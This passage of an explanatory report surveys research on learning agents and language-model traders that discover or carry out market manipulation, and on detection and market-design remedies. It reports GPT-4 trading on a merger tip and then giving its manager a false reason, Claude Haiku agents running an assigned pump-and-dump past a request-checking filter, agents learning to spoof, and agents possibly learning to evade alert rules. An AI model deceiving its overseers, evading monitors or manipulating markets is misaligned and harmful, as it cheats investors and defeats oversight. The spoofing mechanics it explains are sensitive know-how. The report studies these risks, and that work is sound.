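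Byrd then replaced the scripted spoofer with a Q-learning agent. Its state consisted of seven yes-or-no conditions:

- whether it held shares
- whether it had bought them at a good price
- whether the current price was good for buying
- whether selling would reach its profit target
- whether selling would exceed its loss limit
- whether it had unfilled orders
- whether the market had moved since it placed them

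The agent could buy at once, place a bid slightly below the current price, sell its shares, cancel its orders, replace its bid at a new price, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss from each sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It trained for 10 simulated days, and Byrd measured its results over the next 10. Byrd did 10 separate runs for each version of the agent.

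A version that could only buy at once, sell or do nothing earned an average of $405 a day, and its recogniser score was practically zero. With all six actions, the agent averaged $23,644 a day when its waiting bids were for 750 shares and $120,997 when they were for 1,500. It earned less with larger bids.

Byrd concluded that the unrestricted agent had learned to spoof. Its average recogniser score was 0.755. Its profits were similar to those of programs written to spoof, and most of those profits came from the book-readers. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects happened when other traders sold into its false bids.

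Nobody told this agent to spoof, but Byrd had given it actions that made spoofing easy to learn. The waiting bids had a fixed size and distance from the market price, and the agent could move them with a single action when the market moved. Byrd had confirmed beforehand that a fixed set of rules could spoof profitably with these actions. Seven yes-or-no conditions allow at most 128 states, so the agent had no more than 768 estimates to learn. An agent that had to choose the size, price and timing of every order would face a much longer search.

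### Steering the learner away

Byrd next used the recogniser to discourage spoofing during training, in two ways. One reduces the reward for a profitable sale:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ),

where r is the original reward and Θ is the recogniser's score for the agent's last 20 order actions. A profit of $1,000 counts as $1,000 if the score is 0, but only $100 if it is 0.9.

The other method changes how the agent chooses its next action. The agent normally picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is its estimate for that action. If the estimate is 3 for placing a bid and 2 for doing nothing, the agent places the bid 73% of the time. Byrd's method adds each possible action to the agent's recent history, uses the recogniser to score the result, and multiplies Q by 1 − Θ, where Θ is the score. If the bid scores 0.9 and doing nothing scores 0, the estimate for the bid shrinks to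 0.3, and the agent places it only 15% of the time. When an estimate is negative, the formula has the opposite effect, because a high score moves the estimate closer to zero and makes the action more likely.

| Trader | Average daily profit | Average recogniser score | Average daily loss of a book-reader, excluding the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rules | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Restricted learner | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
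| Spoofing fixed rules | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Unrestricted learner, bids for 2,500 shares | $61,764 | 0.755 (all bid sizes) | $756,587 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |
| Learner with adjusted rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |

Both methods cut the recogniser score by about 90% or more and eliminated the very large losses. They also reduced the agent's profit by about two-thirds compared with the unrestricted learner in the table.

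Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned good profits without learning to spoof, but the size of those profits is a reason to doubt this. The guided agents earned about 40 times as much as the honest rules, and book-readers lost about 50 times as much to them as to the honest trader. The guided agents may have found an honest way to profit from waiting orders, one that the honest rules and the restricted learner did not use. But they may also have kept misleading the book-readers with sequences that the recogniser did not detect.

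We can't tell from the scores whether an agent gave up spoofing or learned to spoof in a way that looks different, because the same recogniser both trained the agents and scored them. A second recogniser, trained on other examples and kept out of the agents' training, would have been a better test. It would also help to know how often the guided agents' large bids traded, and whether the agents were better off when those bids traded. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour that the recogniser detects.

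### Evidence from Nasdaq order books

Byrd's simulated traders may be unusually easy to fool. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas instead measured how orders traded on Nasdaq and asked what a successful learning algorithm would do under those conditions.

Their agent is a market maker. Its state is the number of units it holds and whether the book is buy-heavy, balanced or sell-heavy. It can place a small or large bid, place a small or large offer, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. Limit orders expire before the next step, so the agent doesn't decide separately whether to cancel. The reward for each step is

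change in wealth − αq²,

where q is the number of units the agent then holds, and α measures how much it dislikes the risk of holding them. No single action counts as spoofing. The researchers define it as a large order on one side of the book followed, at the next step, by a limit order on the other side.

They worked out the best possible strategy, which a successful learner would eventually reach whatever method it used, and proved that this strategy includes spoofing for some values of α under certain conditions. The main conditions are that offers trade more often than bids when the book is buy-heavy, and less often when it is sell-heavy. All six shares they studied met these conditions in April 2023, whether the agent acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second.

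Their figures for Intel show why the sequence can be profitable. An offer at the best ask had a 9.7% chance of trading within five seconds when the book was sell-heavy and a 23.5% chance when it was buy-heavy. If the book stays sell-heavy, a market maker who offers one unit for two periods in a row has an 18.5% chance of selling it. If the market maker instead places a large bid in the first period that makes the book buy-heavy, and offers the unit only in the second, the chance is 23.5%. When the book starts balanced, two ordinary offers have a 25.8% chance, slightly better than the sequence. The sequence's advantage in that case has to come partly from the large bid itself, which may trade and earn half the spread.

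Cartea and colleagues found that the market maker sometimes does better if its large order trades. If the order is a bid, for example, the market maker buys a unit from someone who sells into it, then quickly resells the unit in the buy-heavy book that the bid has created. When the market maker acted every five seconds in Amazon shares, spoofing was optimal only when it did better if the order traded, at least in the example they plotted. In Cisco shares, there were also cases in which it did better if the order did not trade.

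*Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, a thesis by García Arenas (2025), revises the model and calls the behaviour spoofing only if the agent does better when the large order is not filled. One can check this by comparing the agent's expected future reward with and without a fill. The thesis calls the other case manipulation for a round-trip trade. This distinction weakens the original claim somewhat, because some of what the 2023 paper called spoofing may involve orders that do not leave the agent worse off when filled.

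The model also predicts that learned spoofing is less likely when an agent is more averse to holding shares, because an executed false order is then worse for it. Above a certain value of α, the agent never spoofs. It also spoofs over a smaller range of values as the spread narrows, because each sale by limit order then earns less.

These results depend on how a large order affects the book. The basic model assumes that the order always makes the book lean the right way by the next step, and that no more than one unit of it can trade. For most of the shares, the conditions still hold if the order fails to do this a fifth to half of the time, depending on the share. For Cisco and Intel, which had the longest queues, it can fail at most 4% to 20% of the time, depending on how often the agent acts. García Arenas also let more than one unit trade, and found that manipulation could still arise.

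The researchers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, only when they put two market makers in the same market. These agents sometimes benefited from each other's false orders. But each began with the best strategy for a market maker trading alone, which already included spoofing. The experiment therefore shows that spoofing can survive further learning, but not that the agents would have discovered it from scratch.

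### Would it happen on a real exchange?

Real traders react to false orders, as the profits of Coscia and others show. Cartea and colleagues also cite a survey by the Dutch market regulator in which algorithmic trading firms named order-book imbalance as one of the main signals their programs use. Spoofing can therefore produce a reward in real markets, but it is harder to establish whether a learning algorithm could discover it.

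In the simulations, the reward was unusually large and easy to notice. Byrd's agent reached the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, at least 600 times faster than any of the book-readers. The book-readers also could not learn, whereas a real firm that lost $757,000 a day to the same pattern would change its program or switch it off. Wang and Wellman's simulations suggest that adaptive rivals would probably reduce the profit from spoofing but not eliminate it. García Arenas notes that the chances of trading in the Nasdaq model may change once others adapt to the agent.

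Random price moves also make spoofing harder to learn. In the invented example at the start of this section, spoofing raised the agent's average earnings by about $12 a round. If price moves made its results vary by $400 a round, the agent would need more than 4,000 rounds before the average gain was twice the typical error in measuring it. A high-frequency trader could complete that many quickly, but other traders might change their behaviour in the meantime.

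In July 2026, Tsaknaki and colleagues tested the effect of noise using a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The agent traded for 21 steps in a simulated market, starting and ending with no shares. One large sale lowered the price by less than many small purchases raised it, so the agent could manipulate the market without placing false orders. When volatility was low enough, it learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the end, and it made a profit after only 500 practice rounds.

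The agent succeeded at an intermediate volatility. At a volatility more than five times as high, based on Microsoft shares in 2018, its average profit over 1,000 test rounds was indistinguishable from luck. So was the profit from the best strategy that the researchers could compute with full knowledge of the market.

The reward and the rules helped the agent achieve even that success. The reward at each step rose with the value of the shares the agent bought, which encouraged it to buy early, and the rules forced it to sell at the end. The researchers note that reversing the sign of this part of the reward makes the agent sell first. The study is good evidence that noise can hide a manipulative strategy, but weaker evidence that an agent rewarded only for cash profit would find one.

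The learners in all these studies were small by 2026 standards. A larger network could process the whole order book and choose among many more kinds of action, which might let it discover strategies that no researcher had scripted, but it would also have far more useless sequences of actions to try. Neither Byrd's 768 estimates nor the failure at high volatility reliably predicts what such an agent would do.

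Trial and error on a live exchange is expensive, so a firm is likely to train its agent in a simulator first, and the simulated traders largely determine what it learns. If they are as easy to fool as Byrd's book-readers, the agent may learn to spoof before it starts live trading. It could then place false orders on the exchange even if they earned nothing there, at least until further training changed its estimates.

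## What other kinds of manipulation have learning agents found?

Learning agents in simulated markets have found several other ways to profit at someone else's expense. Researchers often describe these strategies as new, which can mean three different things:

- The scheme is old, but the agent found it independently. Learned spoofing is an example.
- The scheme is old, but the agent carries it out through a new channel.
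- No existing rule describes the conduct.

Most of the clear results so far involve old schemes. Research on conduct that no rule describes is more surprising but also more disputed.

### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

A financial benchmark is a price that contracts refer to, such as a share's closing price or its volume-weighted average price (VWAP) for the day. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025), contracts worth trillions of dollars depend on benchmarks calculated from real trades. Anyone who holds such a contract may have a reason to trade at a loss to move the benchmark.

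Suppose an agent has agreed to sell 500,000 shares at today's VWAP. It buys 100,000 shares on the exchange, which raises the VWAP from $20.00 to $20.04. If it pays four cents too much for each share, it loses $4,000 when the price falls back, but the contract brings in an extra $20,000. On these assumptions, the scheme is profitable whenever the contract covers more shares than the agent buys.

In *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, Rauterberg, Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman tested whether a learning agent would discover this. Their simulated exchange had a limit order book, traders with private reasons to buy or sell and, in some versions, a market maker. The agent traded on the exchange and also held assets whose value depended on the VWAP. Its only goal was to maximise profit.

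The researchers trained agents by two methods. One was a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network and picks from a fixed list of actions. The other was deep deterministic policy gradient, which can pick any value within a range. Both agents learned to trade heavily at a loss on the exchange and earned more from the benchmark than they lost.

Nobody told the agents to move the benchmark, but their reward included the contract's payoff, so they earned more whenever the VWAP moved in their favor. This made the scheme easier for them to discover. Such a reward is also realistic, because a trading firm normally cares about its profit across all its positions. Two training methods gave the same result, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of either one.

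The agents independently found a known scheme, as Mizuta's agent did with pump-and-dump. Neil Phillips moved a currency rate to make his option pay out, and India's regulator accuses Jane Street of doing something similar with an index.

Rauterberg reports that the other traders on the exchange gained overall because the manipulator traded with them at a loss, so they had no incentive to report the manipulation. The losers were people on the other side of the contract, who might not trade on the exchange at all. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, a working paper by Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), the other traders followed simple, partly random rules and could not adapt. On a real exchange, other firms might notice the unusual buying and trade against it, which would make the benchmark more expensive to move.

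### Slanting social-media posts

In a classic pump-and-dump, the trader raises a share's price by making exaggerated claims about it. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) tested whether an agent could learn to do this with posts written by a language model.

About every 30 seconds, the agent produced two numbers. The first was how many shares to buy or sell. The second, from −1 to 1, set the tone of a post about the share in a simulated social-media feed. The software translated this number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" or "neutral" and inserted it in a prompt for Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, which wrote the post.

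A second trading program read a sample of the feed about once a minute. It classified each post as positive, neutral or negative and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. The learning agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and the agent had no information about what its second number did.

Byrd ran this experiment on real Nasdaq order records for eight companies and one fund over five days. The agent earned an average of $533 a day without posts and $803 with them, an increase of about 50%. Its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to manipulate the other program.

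The evidence for this is weaker than the 50% suggests. The program that read the posts lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, so almost all of the agent's extra $270 came from elsewhere. The results also varied so widely that, if we treat the 180 runs in each experiment as independent, the improvement is only about 1.4 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. Comparing runs for the same share on the same day might give a clearer answer. Byrd also measured these profits on the hour of data the agent had trained on. In an earlier test without posts, the agent's average profit was more than $500 in the training hour but only about $20 in a later half-hour.

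The experiment is still useful because it shows how an old scheme could work through posts written by a language model. The agent controlled only the mood of each post, and Llama supplied the claims. One post said that traders were unloading 10,000 Apple shares in a matter of minutes, which had not happened, and also accused someone else of a pump-and-dump. A firm could therefore spread false statements about a share without anyone there writing or requesting them.

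Byrd suggests replacing the program that reads the posts with a learning agent, which might start to ignore them once they became unreliable. Human readers might do the same, but for now some evidently respond to AI-assisted posts. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, found that such posts on WallStreetBets, a forum for small investors, tended to precede higher trading volume and volatility. On the investment site Seeking Alpha, AI use was associated with better-informed trading by small investors and narrower spreads. Neither finding is evidence of manipulation, and AI use on WallStreetBets also followed surges in buying.

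### Profiting by holding back

Two traders with the same private information both do better if neither trades on it too heavily. In the earlier example based on Kyle's model, an insider knows that a $20 share is worth $21. Suppose instead that two insiders know this, and that each share traded still moves the price by as much as it would if they were competing.

| What the insiders do | Shares they buy | Average price | Profit |
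|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 7,071 each | $20.67 | $2,357 each |
| Both hold back | 5,303 each | $20.50 | $2,652 each |
| One cheats while the other holds back | 7,955 and 5,303 | $20.63 | $2,983 and $1,989 |

Cheating earns an insider an extra $331 in one round. But if it makes both insiders compete afterwards, the cheat loses $295 in each later round, so cheating is unprofitable if the competition lasts two rounds or more. Human traders could agree to hold back, though that would be illegal collusion.

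In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) identified two mechanisms by which learning agents in a simulated market can sustain such profits without agreement, communication or intent.

One kind relies on the threat of punishment. The agents can't see each other's orders, but they can see the price. In a price-trigger strategy, an agent holds back until the price moves further than it should if both are holding back, then trades aggressively for a while. The other agent earns less during that time and learns that trading too aggressively lowers its profits. Dou told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, "No one will trade too aggressively relative to others."

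This works only if agents can detect cheating from the price. In the table, cheating raises the price by 12.5 cents, but noise trading typically moves it by 47 cents in either direction, so an agent could hardly detect the cheating. With a tenth as much noise trading and the same price impact per share, noise would move the price by only about 5 cents, making cheating much easier to detect.

The other mechanism is a learning bias that the agents share. Suppose a small order always earns $260, while a large one either earns $1,300 or loses $700, with equal chances. The large order earns more on average, $300. An agent that starts with the correct estimate and moves it a tenth of the way towards each result will lower it to $200 after a single loss. It then switches to small orders, so it no longer gets the results that would correct its estimate. If the large order wins first, the estimate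 rises to $400 and the agent keeps placing large orders, but two losses in a row would then lower the estimate to $191. Agents therefore tend to give up on large orders too early. When two agents both do this, they both place small orders, as if they had agreed to.

In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) calls the first mechanism, the threat of punishment, "artificial intelligence" and the second, the learning bias, "artificial stupidity". The first sustains the profits when there is little noise, and the second when there is a lot. In both cases, prices reflect less of what the informed traders know. In the table, a share worth $21 trades at $20.50 when the insiders hold back and $20.67 when they compete.

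Of the results so far, this one comes closest to conduct that no rule describes. The threat of punishment is a familiar idea, since economists have studied price-trigger strategies since at least the 1980s, but competition law mainly covers agreements. The learning bias is stranger, because each agent makes a mistake that happens to benefit the other. The agents place no false orders, and it isn't obvious what a regulator would prohibit.

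### How fragile is the collusion?

High profits alone don't show that an agent would punish another for cheating. Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by making two copies of a running market and forcing one agent to cheat for a single round in one of them. Both copies used the same random numbers, so any difference in the other agent's behaviour was a response to the cheating.

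They first tried the test on Q-learning agents that set prices for competing products. When one agent cheated by cutting its price, the other cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and cheating lost money. The test can therefore detect punishment when it exists.

In a version of Kyle's market, however, agents using the same learning method held back almost as much as a cartel would, but when one cheated, the other did not respond. The cheating agent gained 23% of a normal round's profit under competition. Agents trained to maximize only the current round's profit, for which later punishment was irrelevant, held back even more. Tran and Yu attribute this to the learning bias that Dou and colleagues had described. The effect disappeared when the researchers also updated the agents' estimates for orders they had not placed.

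With much less noise trading, the other agent did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. This casts some doubt on how well the threat of punishment works in trading, though a different market or training method might produce a stronger response.

Collusion that depends on a shared mistake should be fragile, because a firm that trained its agent better could trade more heavily and keep the extra profit. Its competitors would then have a reason to fix their own agents. But they would have to notice the problem, which is difficult when profits are already higher than under competition.

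Tran and Yu also show how a simple habit can look like collusion. They use an index that is 0 when two traders compete fully and 1 when they trade like a cartel. If both traders always order b units for each unit of the asset's value, the index is

4 × (1 − √2 × b / s),

where s is the amount of noise trading relative to the uncertainty about the asset's value. With b = 1, the index is −1.7 when s is 1, which suggests reckless competition. When s is 2, it is 1.2, which looks like a cartel. The traders are following the same rule in both cases.

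This happened with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning. It learned to order exactly the value stated in its prompt, and when s was 2 it earned about as much as a member of a cartel. It placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader, so it wasn't colluding with anyone.

### Execution agents that stop racing each other

Agents that execute large orders may also learn to hold back. Suppose two funds must each sell 10,000 shares over two rounds. Every 1,000 shares that either fund sells in the first round lower the second-round price by 1 cent. In each round, a fund's own sales also lower the price it gets by 1.25 cents per 1,000 shares.

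If both funds sell half their shares in each round, price impact costs each fund $1,125. Either fund could save money by selling more in the first round, before the other's sales have lowered the price. But when both do this, they each sell 7,500 shares in the first round and lose $1,156.

In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of agents in a game of this kind. Agents that saw the current state of the market but not its history stayed close to the competitive outcome. Agents that also saw recent prices and their own past trades kept their costs below that level much more often and for longer, though their costs were still higher than if both had sold evenly. Memory probably helps because it lets an agent react to what the other has been doing.

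Some agents that chose their entire schedule in advance also appeared to beat the competitive outcome, depending on how the researchers set up the game. These agents could not react during a sale, so lower costs alone do not prove cooperation.

No rule clearly describes this conduct, and it probably shouldn't be called manipulation. Both agents' orders are all meant to trade, and the agents save money mainly by not rushing. Buyers pay slightly more than they would if the sellers hurried to sell before each other, but the members of a pension fund that sold this way would probably be pleased with the result.

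### Planning agents and bubbles

The agents in the collusion study reacted to the current state of the market. The same researchers have since studied agents that plan by anticipating how their current actions will affect later opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with a few informed speculators, investors who follow trends, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct the price.

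The planning agents learned to buy aggressively at the same time, which pushed up the price and attracted the trend-followers. The planning agents then coordinated their selling to the trend-followers. They could also do the reverse, driving the price too low and then buying back. They did this without communicating, and their trading made the market more volatile.

Coordinating on a bubble is harder than holding back. Suppose two agents have each bought 10,000 shares at about $20.50 and the price has reached $22. Whoever sells first gets close to $22, while the other may get only $21, so each has a reason to sell early. An agent can also undermine the plan at the start by buying too little. This is hard to punish because there is little profit to take away if no large bubble forms. The planning agents dealt with both problems by learning a series of price triggers, which made their next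 trades depend on how the price had moved so far.

Mizuta's single agent found the same old scheme, but the planning agents coordinated it without an agreement, and existing rules may not cover that. However, they settled on the most destabilising strategies only when trend-following was strong. In a real market, better-funded arbitrageurs might sell early and stop the bubble, and trend-followers who kept losing money might change their approach.

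### Tests of language models as traders

Language models are trained on text that describes insider trading, spoofing and pump-and-dump schemes, so they don't have to discover them by trial and error. Researchers have mostly tested whether a model will use such a scheme when it has the opportunity or is instructed to.

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an influential early test in which GPT-4 acted as a trader at an invented firm and was under pressure to improve its results. It received a tip about an unannounced merger, though it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It often bought the shares anyway and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The test showed that a trading agent could break a rule it had been given and hide the fact, although both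 the offence and the method were already known and GPT-4 is now an old model.

In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated crypto exchange with ten agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents could trade, send messages and launch their own tokens. The researchers told one agent to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan its exit. Other agents had roles such as promoter, short seller or small investor.

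The agents chose their own words, trades and timing. In one run that the researchers reconstructed in detail, agents coordinated in private and promoted a token in public, and a follower took a position in it. Software that checked each financial request blocked repeated attempts to sell but later let a request through, and the seller's token balance changed in the same round. The researchers could not confirm that this request caused the change.

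The prompts assigned the scheme, so this isn't a discovery. But the result shows that a small, inexpensive model can carry out a pump-and-dump over many rounds from a general description, working out the details as it goes.

Tran and Yu gave language models less guidance. Their prompts described the market and asked for the highest total profit, but never mentioned competition, collusion or punishment. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as much as a fully competitive trader would. An older, smaller model, Qwen3-8B, responded too little to the amount of noise trading, so it looked very competitive in a market with little of it and collusive in one with a lot. Neither model punished cheating.

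In the separate game of setting product prices, only one of the nine prompted agents, the one using GPT-5.2, clearly responded to price cuts in a way that could enforce a cartel. Two of its eight sessions ended with cartel-like prices. Most of the agents that wrote about starting a price war never started one, so a model's written plans can also be a poor guide to its behavior.

### Stronger agents and real markets

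Most of the learners in these studies are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results don't show the limit of what a trading agent could find. Byrd's language model had at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Tran and Yu's trained models had at most 4 billion. Several other studies used simple tables of estimates. A stronger agent might sustain a plan that these learners could not, or find a scheme that needs several markets at once. It might also avoid the learning bias and so compete harder, as GPT-5.5 did in the trading test.

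None of these studies documents a confirmed case of learned manipulation in a real market. Goldstein says that limited data make such cases hard to study, and argues that experiments with AI traders carry over to real markets better than laboratory experiments with people. This argument is reasonable for the AI traders, since a firm could use the same algorithm that a researcher tested, but not for the invented traders in the same experiments.

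Order records can show that an agent moved a benchmark or that two agents held back, but not what reward the agents were trained on or whether anyone told them to do it. To confirm a real case, investigators would need the firm's code, training records and instructions.

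## Would surveillance notice a learned strategy, and what else would limit it?

Surveillance would probably notice an agent that learned to spoof the way Coscia did. Detection programs work from orders, so the same orders set off the same alert whether a person planned them or an agent learned to place them. Surveillance is much less likely to notice a strategy that nobody has described, or one whose profit comes from a market or website that the program has no data on. Some remedies don't depend on recognising the strategy, which makes them attractive against learning agents.

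### What a detector can miss

A rule-based system raises an alert when trading fits a predefined pattern, such as a large order cancelled just after a small trade on the other side. Byrd's unrestricted agent would probably have triggered a rule like that. The agents that learned to move a benchmark would not have, because they made genuine purchases and had no orders to cancel.

If a firm trains its agent with a penalty for each alert, the agent may learn to manipulate in a way the alert rule doesn't cover, even if nobody at the firm wants to evade surveillance.

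A classifier finds trading that resembles its labelled examples. The test in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) used dates from documented enforcement cases and treated all other days as unverified rather than honest. The documented cases involve schemes devised by people, so a classifier trained on them will detect a learned strategy only if it resembles those schemes.

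An anomaly detector, such as the last stage of Lin and Yang's program, has the best chance of catching a new scheme because it needs no examples of it. But reviewers would have to pick the learned strategy out of a long list of innocent anomalies.

Two studies have tested manipulation and detection against each other. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, trained a program to make simulated manipulative orders resemble an honest market maker's, and suggested using the results to train more robust detectors. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, found simulated order patterns that triggered no rule-based alerts. A learned detector flagged all of these patterns, but it also flagged 15% of an honest market maker's sessions. On a real exchange, where manipulation is rare, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber true ones. A detector like this could still help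 reviewers decide which accounts to examine first.

### Evidence outside the order book

For several of the schemes that agents have learned in simulations, the missing evidence isn't in the exchange's records at all.

| Learned scheme | What one exchange's records contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Large cancelled orders opposite small trades | Little, if the records identify the account |
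| Moving a benchmark | Heavy buying at a loss | The contract that pays off |
| Slanting social-media posts | Ordinary purchases and sales | The posts, and who controls the account behind them |
| Holding back together | Fairly small orders from two firms | How much each would have traded in competition |

A regulator can demand a firm's contracts, but it first needs a reason to ask. Posts are public, so a surveillance system can include them in its data. *Hide-and-Shill* (2025) describes a detector that does this. In one test, a language model wrote 1,000 manipulative posts without the usual telltale words. The detector caught 892 of them, compared with 689 for the best of three alternatives and 412 for a program that measured only the mood of each post. All 1,000 posts were manipulative, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would flag posts by honest enthusiasts. An investigator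 would also have to link the author of a post to a trading account.

Language models could read all of this material together, but they aren't yet dependable monitors. In *ReguSim* (2026), which tests whether language models follow and police trading rules, the monitoring models relied partly on names that revealed each trader's role. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the names lowered the monitors' scores by 8 to 18 points out of 100, and that a simple trained classifier did better than any of the monitors. The score combines the share of violations caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

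No outside data would be enough to show that agents are holding back together. An investigator would have to rerun the agents and make one of them cheat, as Tran and Yu did.

### The profit leaves a trace

Manipulation has to move a price and profit from the move, whatever the orders look like. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues cite a similar economic definition, and work by Pirrong (2004) on using economic and statistical analysis to detect manipulation after the event. A detector can therefore look for traders who repeatedly gain from price moves that follow their own orders and then reverse.

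An agent that learns by trial and error needs similar evidence, because it has to distinguish the gain from luck. In the earlier example, the agent needed about 4,400 rounds before its average gain from spoofing was twice the typical error. An investigator with good records of those rounds would have roughly the same evidence. But an exchange that applied this test to 10,000 honest accounts would find about 230 that looked guilty by chance. Raising the threshold to four times the typical error would reduce that to fewer than one, but would require about 18,000 rounds, which a high-frequency agent could still complete quickly.

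Investigators have a harder task than this calculation suggests. The agent can compare spoofing with other actions it tried during training, but an investigator has to estimate what the trader would have earned without the suspicious orders. An agent that learned in a simulator can also start spoofing on its first day of live trading, before any evidence has accumulated. And if the trader profits through a contract elsewhere, the account on the exchange will show a loss.

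The firm that owns the agent is much better placed to detect a learned strategy. It has the code, the reward and the trained agent, and it can run the agent again. García Arenas's test for spoofing is whether an agent does better when its large order is not filled. Outsiders have to infer this from behaviour, but the firm can often calculate it from the agent's own estimates, or simulate both outcomes and compare the results. No such test exists for a human trader. However, a firm has little incentive to investigate an agent that is making money.

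### Hiding the best prices

An exchange can make spoofing less profitable without identifying any spoofers. Lower profits also make spoofing harder to learn, because an agent needs four times as many rounds to detect a gain half as large.

One proposal is to hide the part of the order book where false orders are most useful. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman's *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* simulates an exchange that hides a fixed number of the best price levels on each side and displays the rest. In the invented order book at the start, hiding one level would conceal the 600 shares wanted at $20.01 and the 200 on sale at $20.03. A false bid would have to be at $20.00 or lower for other traders to see it, and they can infer less about where the price is going from bids further from the market.

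The simulation extended Wang and Wellman's earlier one, with the same kind of spoofer and 64 ordinary traders who could choose whether to learn from the order book. With no concealment, prices rose clearly after the false bids appeared. Hiding even one level of the book removed much of that rise and of the spoofer's extra profit, and in some markets the spoofer did best by not spoofing.

Concealment also hides genuine orders. Learning from the book generally remained worthwhile when the exchange hid one or two levels, but many traders gave it up when four were hidden. With small or moderate shocks to the asset's value, ordinary traders were better off overall with one or two levels hidden than with a fully displayed book. With large shocks, they were worse off because hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible.

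The researchers also gave the spoofer ways to search for the hidden prices, but the extra effort and the risk of accidental trades outweighed the gains. The many short-lived orders used in the search would also make the spoofer easier to identify.

This is good evidence that concealment can work against a known kind of spoofer, and the fall in spoofing after the Korea Exchange changed its display suggests that real spoofers respond to it too. But hiding the best prices on a major exchange would be a drastic step, because investors use them to check their brokers' work and dark pools copy them to price trades.

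Traders can also protect themselves by reading the order book more sceptically. In a later version of the simulation, Wang and Wellman and two co-authors designed one strategy that ignores price levels where false orders are likely and another that uses all the orders but corrects its price for the expected bias. Neither requires the exchange to change anything. However, ignoring a price level also discards the information in the honest orders there, and the correction is only as accurate as the trader's guess about how much spoofing there is.

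### Making it harder to cancel

A minimum resting time forbids traders to cancel an order until it has been in the book for, say, one second. A false order would then be more likely to trade, and if it did, the spoofer would have to pay for it. Evidence from Coscia's trial suggests that a one-second minimum would have affected more than 99% of his large orders, but also about 35% of the large orders from other high-frequency traders. It would hardly have affected the Mizuho traders, who usually left their large orders in the book for a few seconds.

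The cost to honest traders could be high. Wang and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Nasdaq in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders, half of them within a second. Suppose a market maker is offering 200 shares at $20.03 when news raises their value to $20.08. If it can't withdraw the offer, a faster trader buys the shares and the market maker loses $10, as much as it earns from five ordinary 200-share trades at a cent a share. It would respond by widening its spread or offering fewer shares.

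Cancellation charges have the same weakness. The spoofer in the earlier example gained $40 and cancelled an order for 30,000 shares, so a charge of 0.14 cents a share, or $42, would have made the spoof unprofitable. At that rate, the market maker that cancels forty orders of 200 shares for each trade would pay $11.20 in charges to earn $2. A flat charge per order would be worse, because the spoofer would pay it once and the market maker forty times.

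To charge only for suspicious-looking cancellations, an exchange would need a reliable detector. Wang and colleagues cite some researchers who support cancellation charges as a deterrent and others who warn that charges discourage market makers and could slow the recovery after a crash. The model by Williams and Skrzypacz predicts less spoofing when honest traders cancel less, which supports charging, but charges would also discourage the honest trading that keeps spreads narrow.

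A random delay is a gentler measure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design*, by Ladley, Oriol and Veryzhenko, describes a simulation in which the exchange held each market order for an unpredictable time before executing it. The delay made spoofing less attractive, because it interferes with spoofing that relies on trading and cancelling in quick succession, and it did not harm overall market quality. The researchers caution that their results aren't generally applicable. According to Aldridge, the American exchange IEX already delays incoming orders, but it does so by a uniform 350 microseconds and in response to the speed race, not spoofing.

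### Trading in batches

Frequent batch auctions would change the market more thoroughly. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them as simultaneous and makes all trades at one price. If buyers at that price want 600 shares and only 300 are for sale, each buyer gets half of what they asked for, so arriving a microsecond earlier gives no advantage. Budish and colleagues proposed this to end the race for speed.

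Batch auctions may also hurt spoofers. In *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022) ran the same spoofing rule in simulated continuous markets and batch auctions. The table gives average gains when the asset's value was less stable.

| Market | Ordinary trader, no spoofer | Ordinary trader, one spoofer | Spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, 100 traders | 3,211 | 2,929 | 3,391 |
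| Batch auction, 100 traders | 3,146 | 3,337 | −5,135 |
| Continuous, 200 traders | 6,420 | 6,049 | 6,664 |
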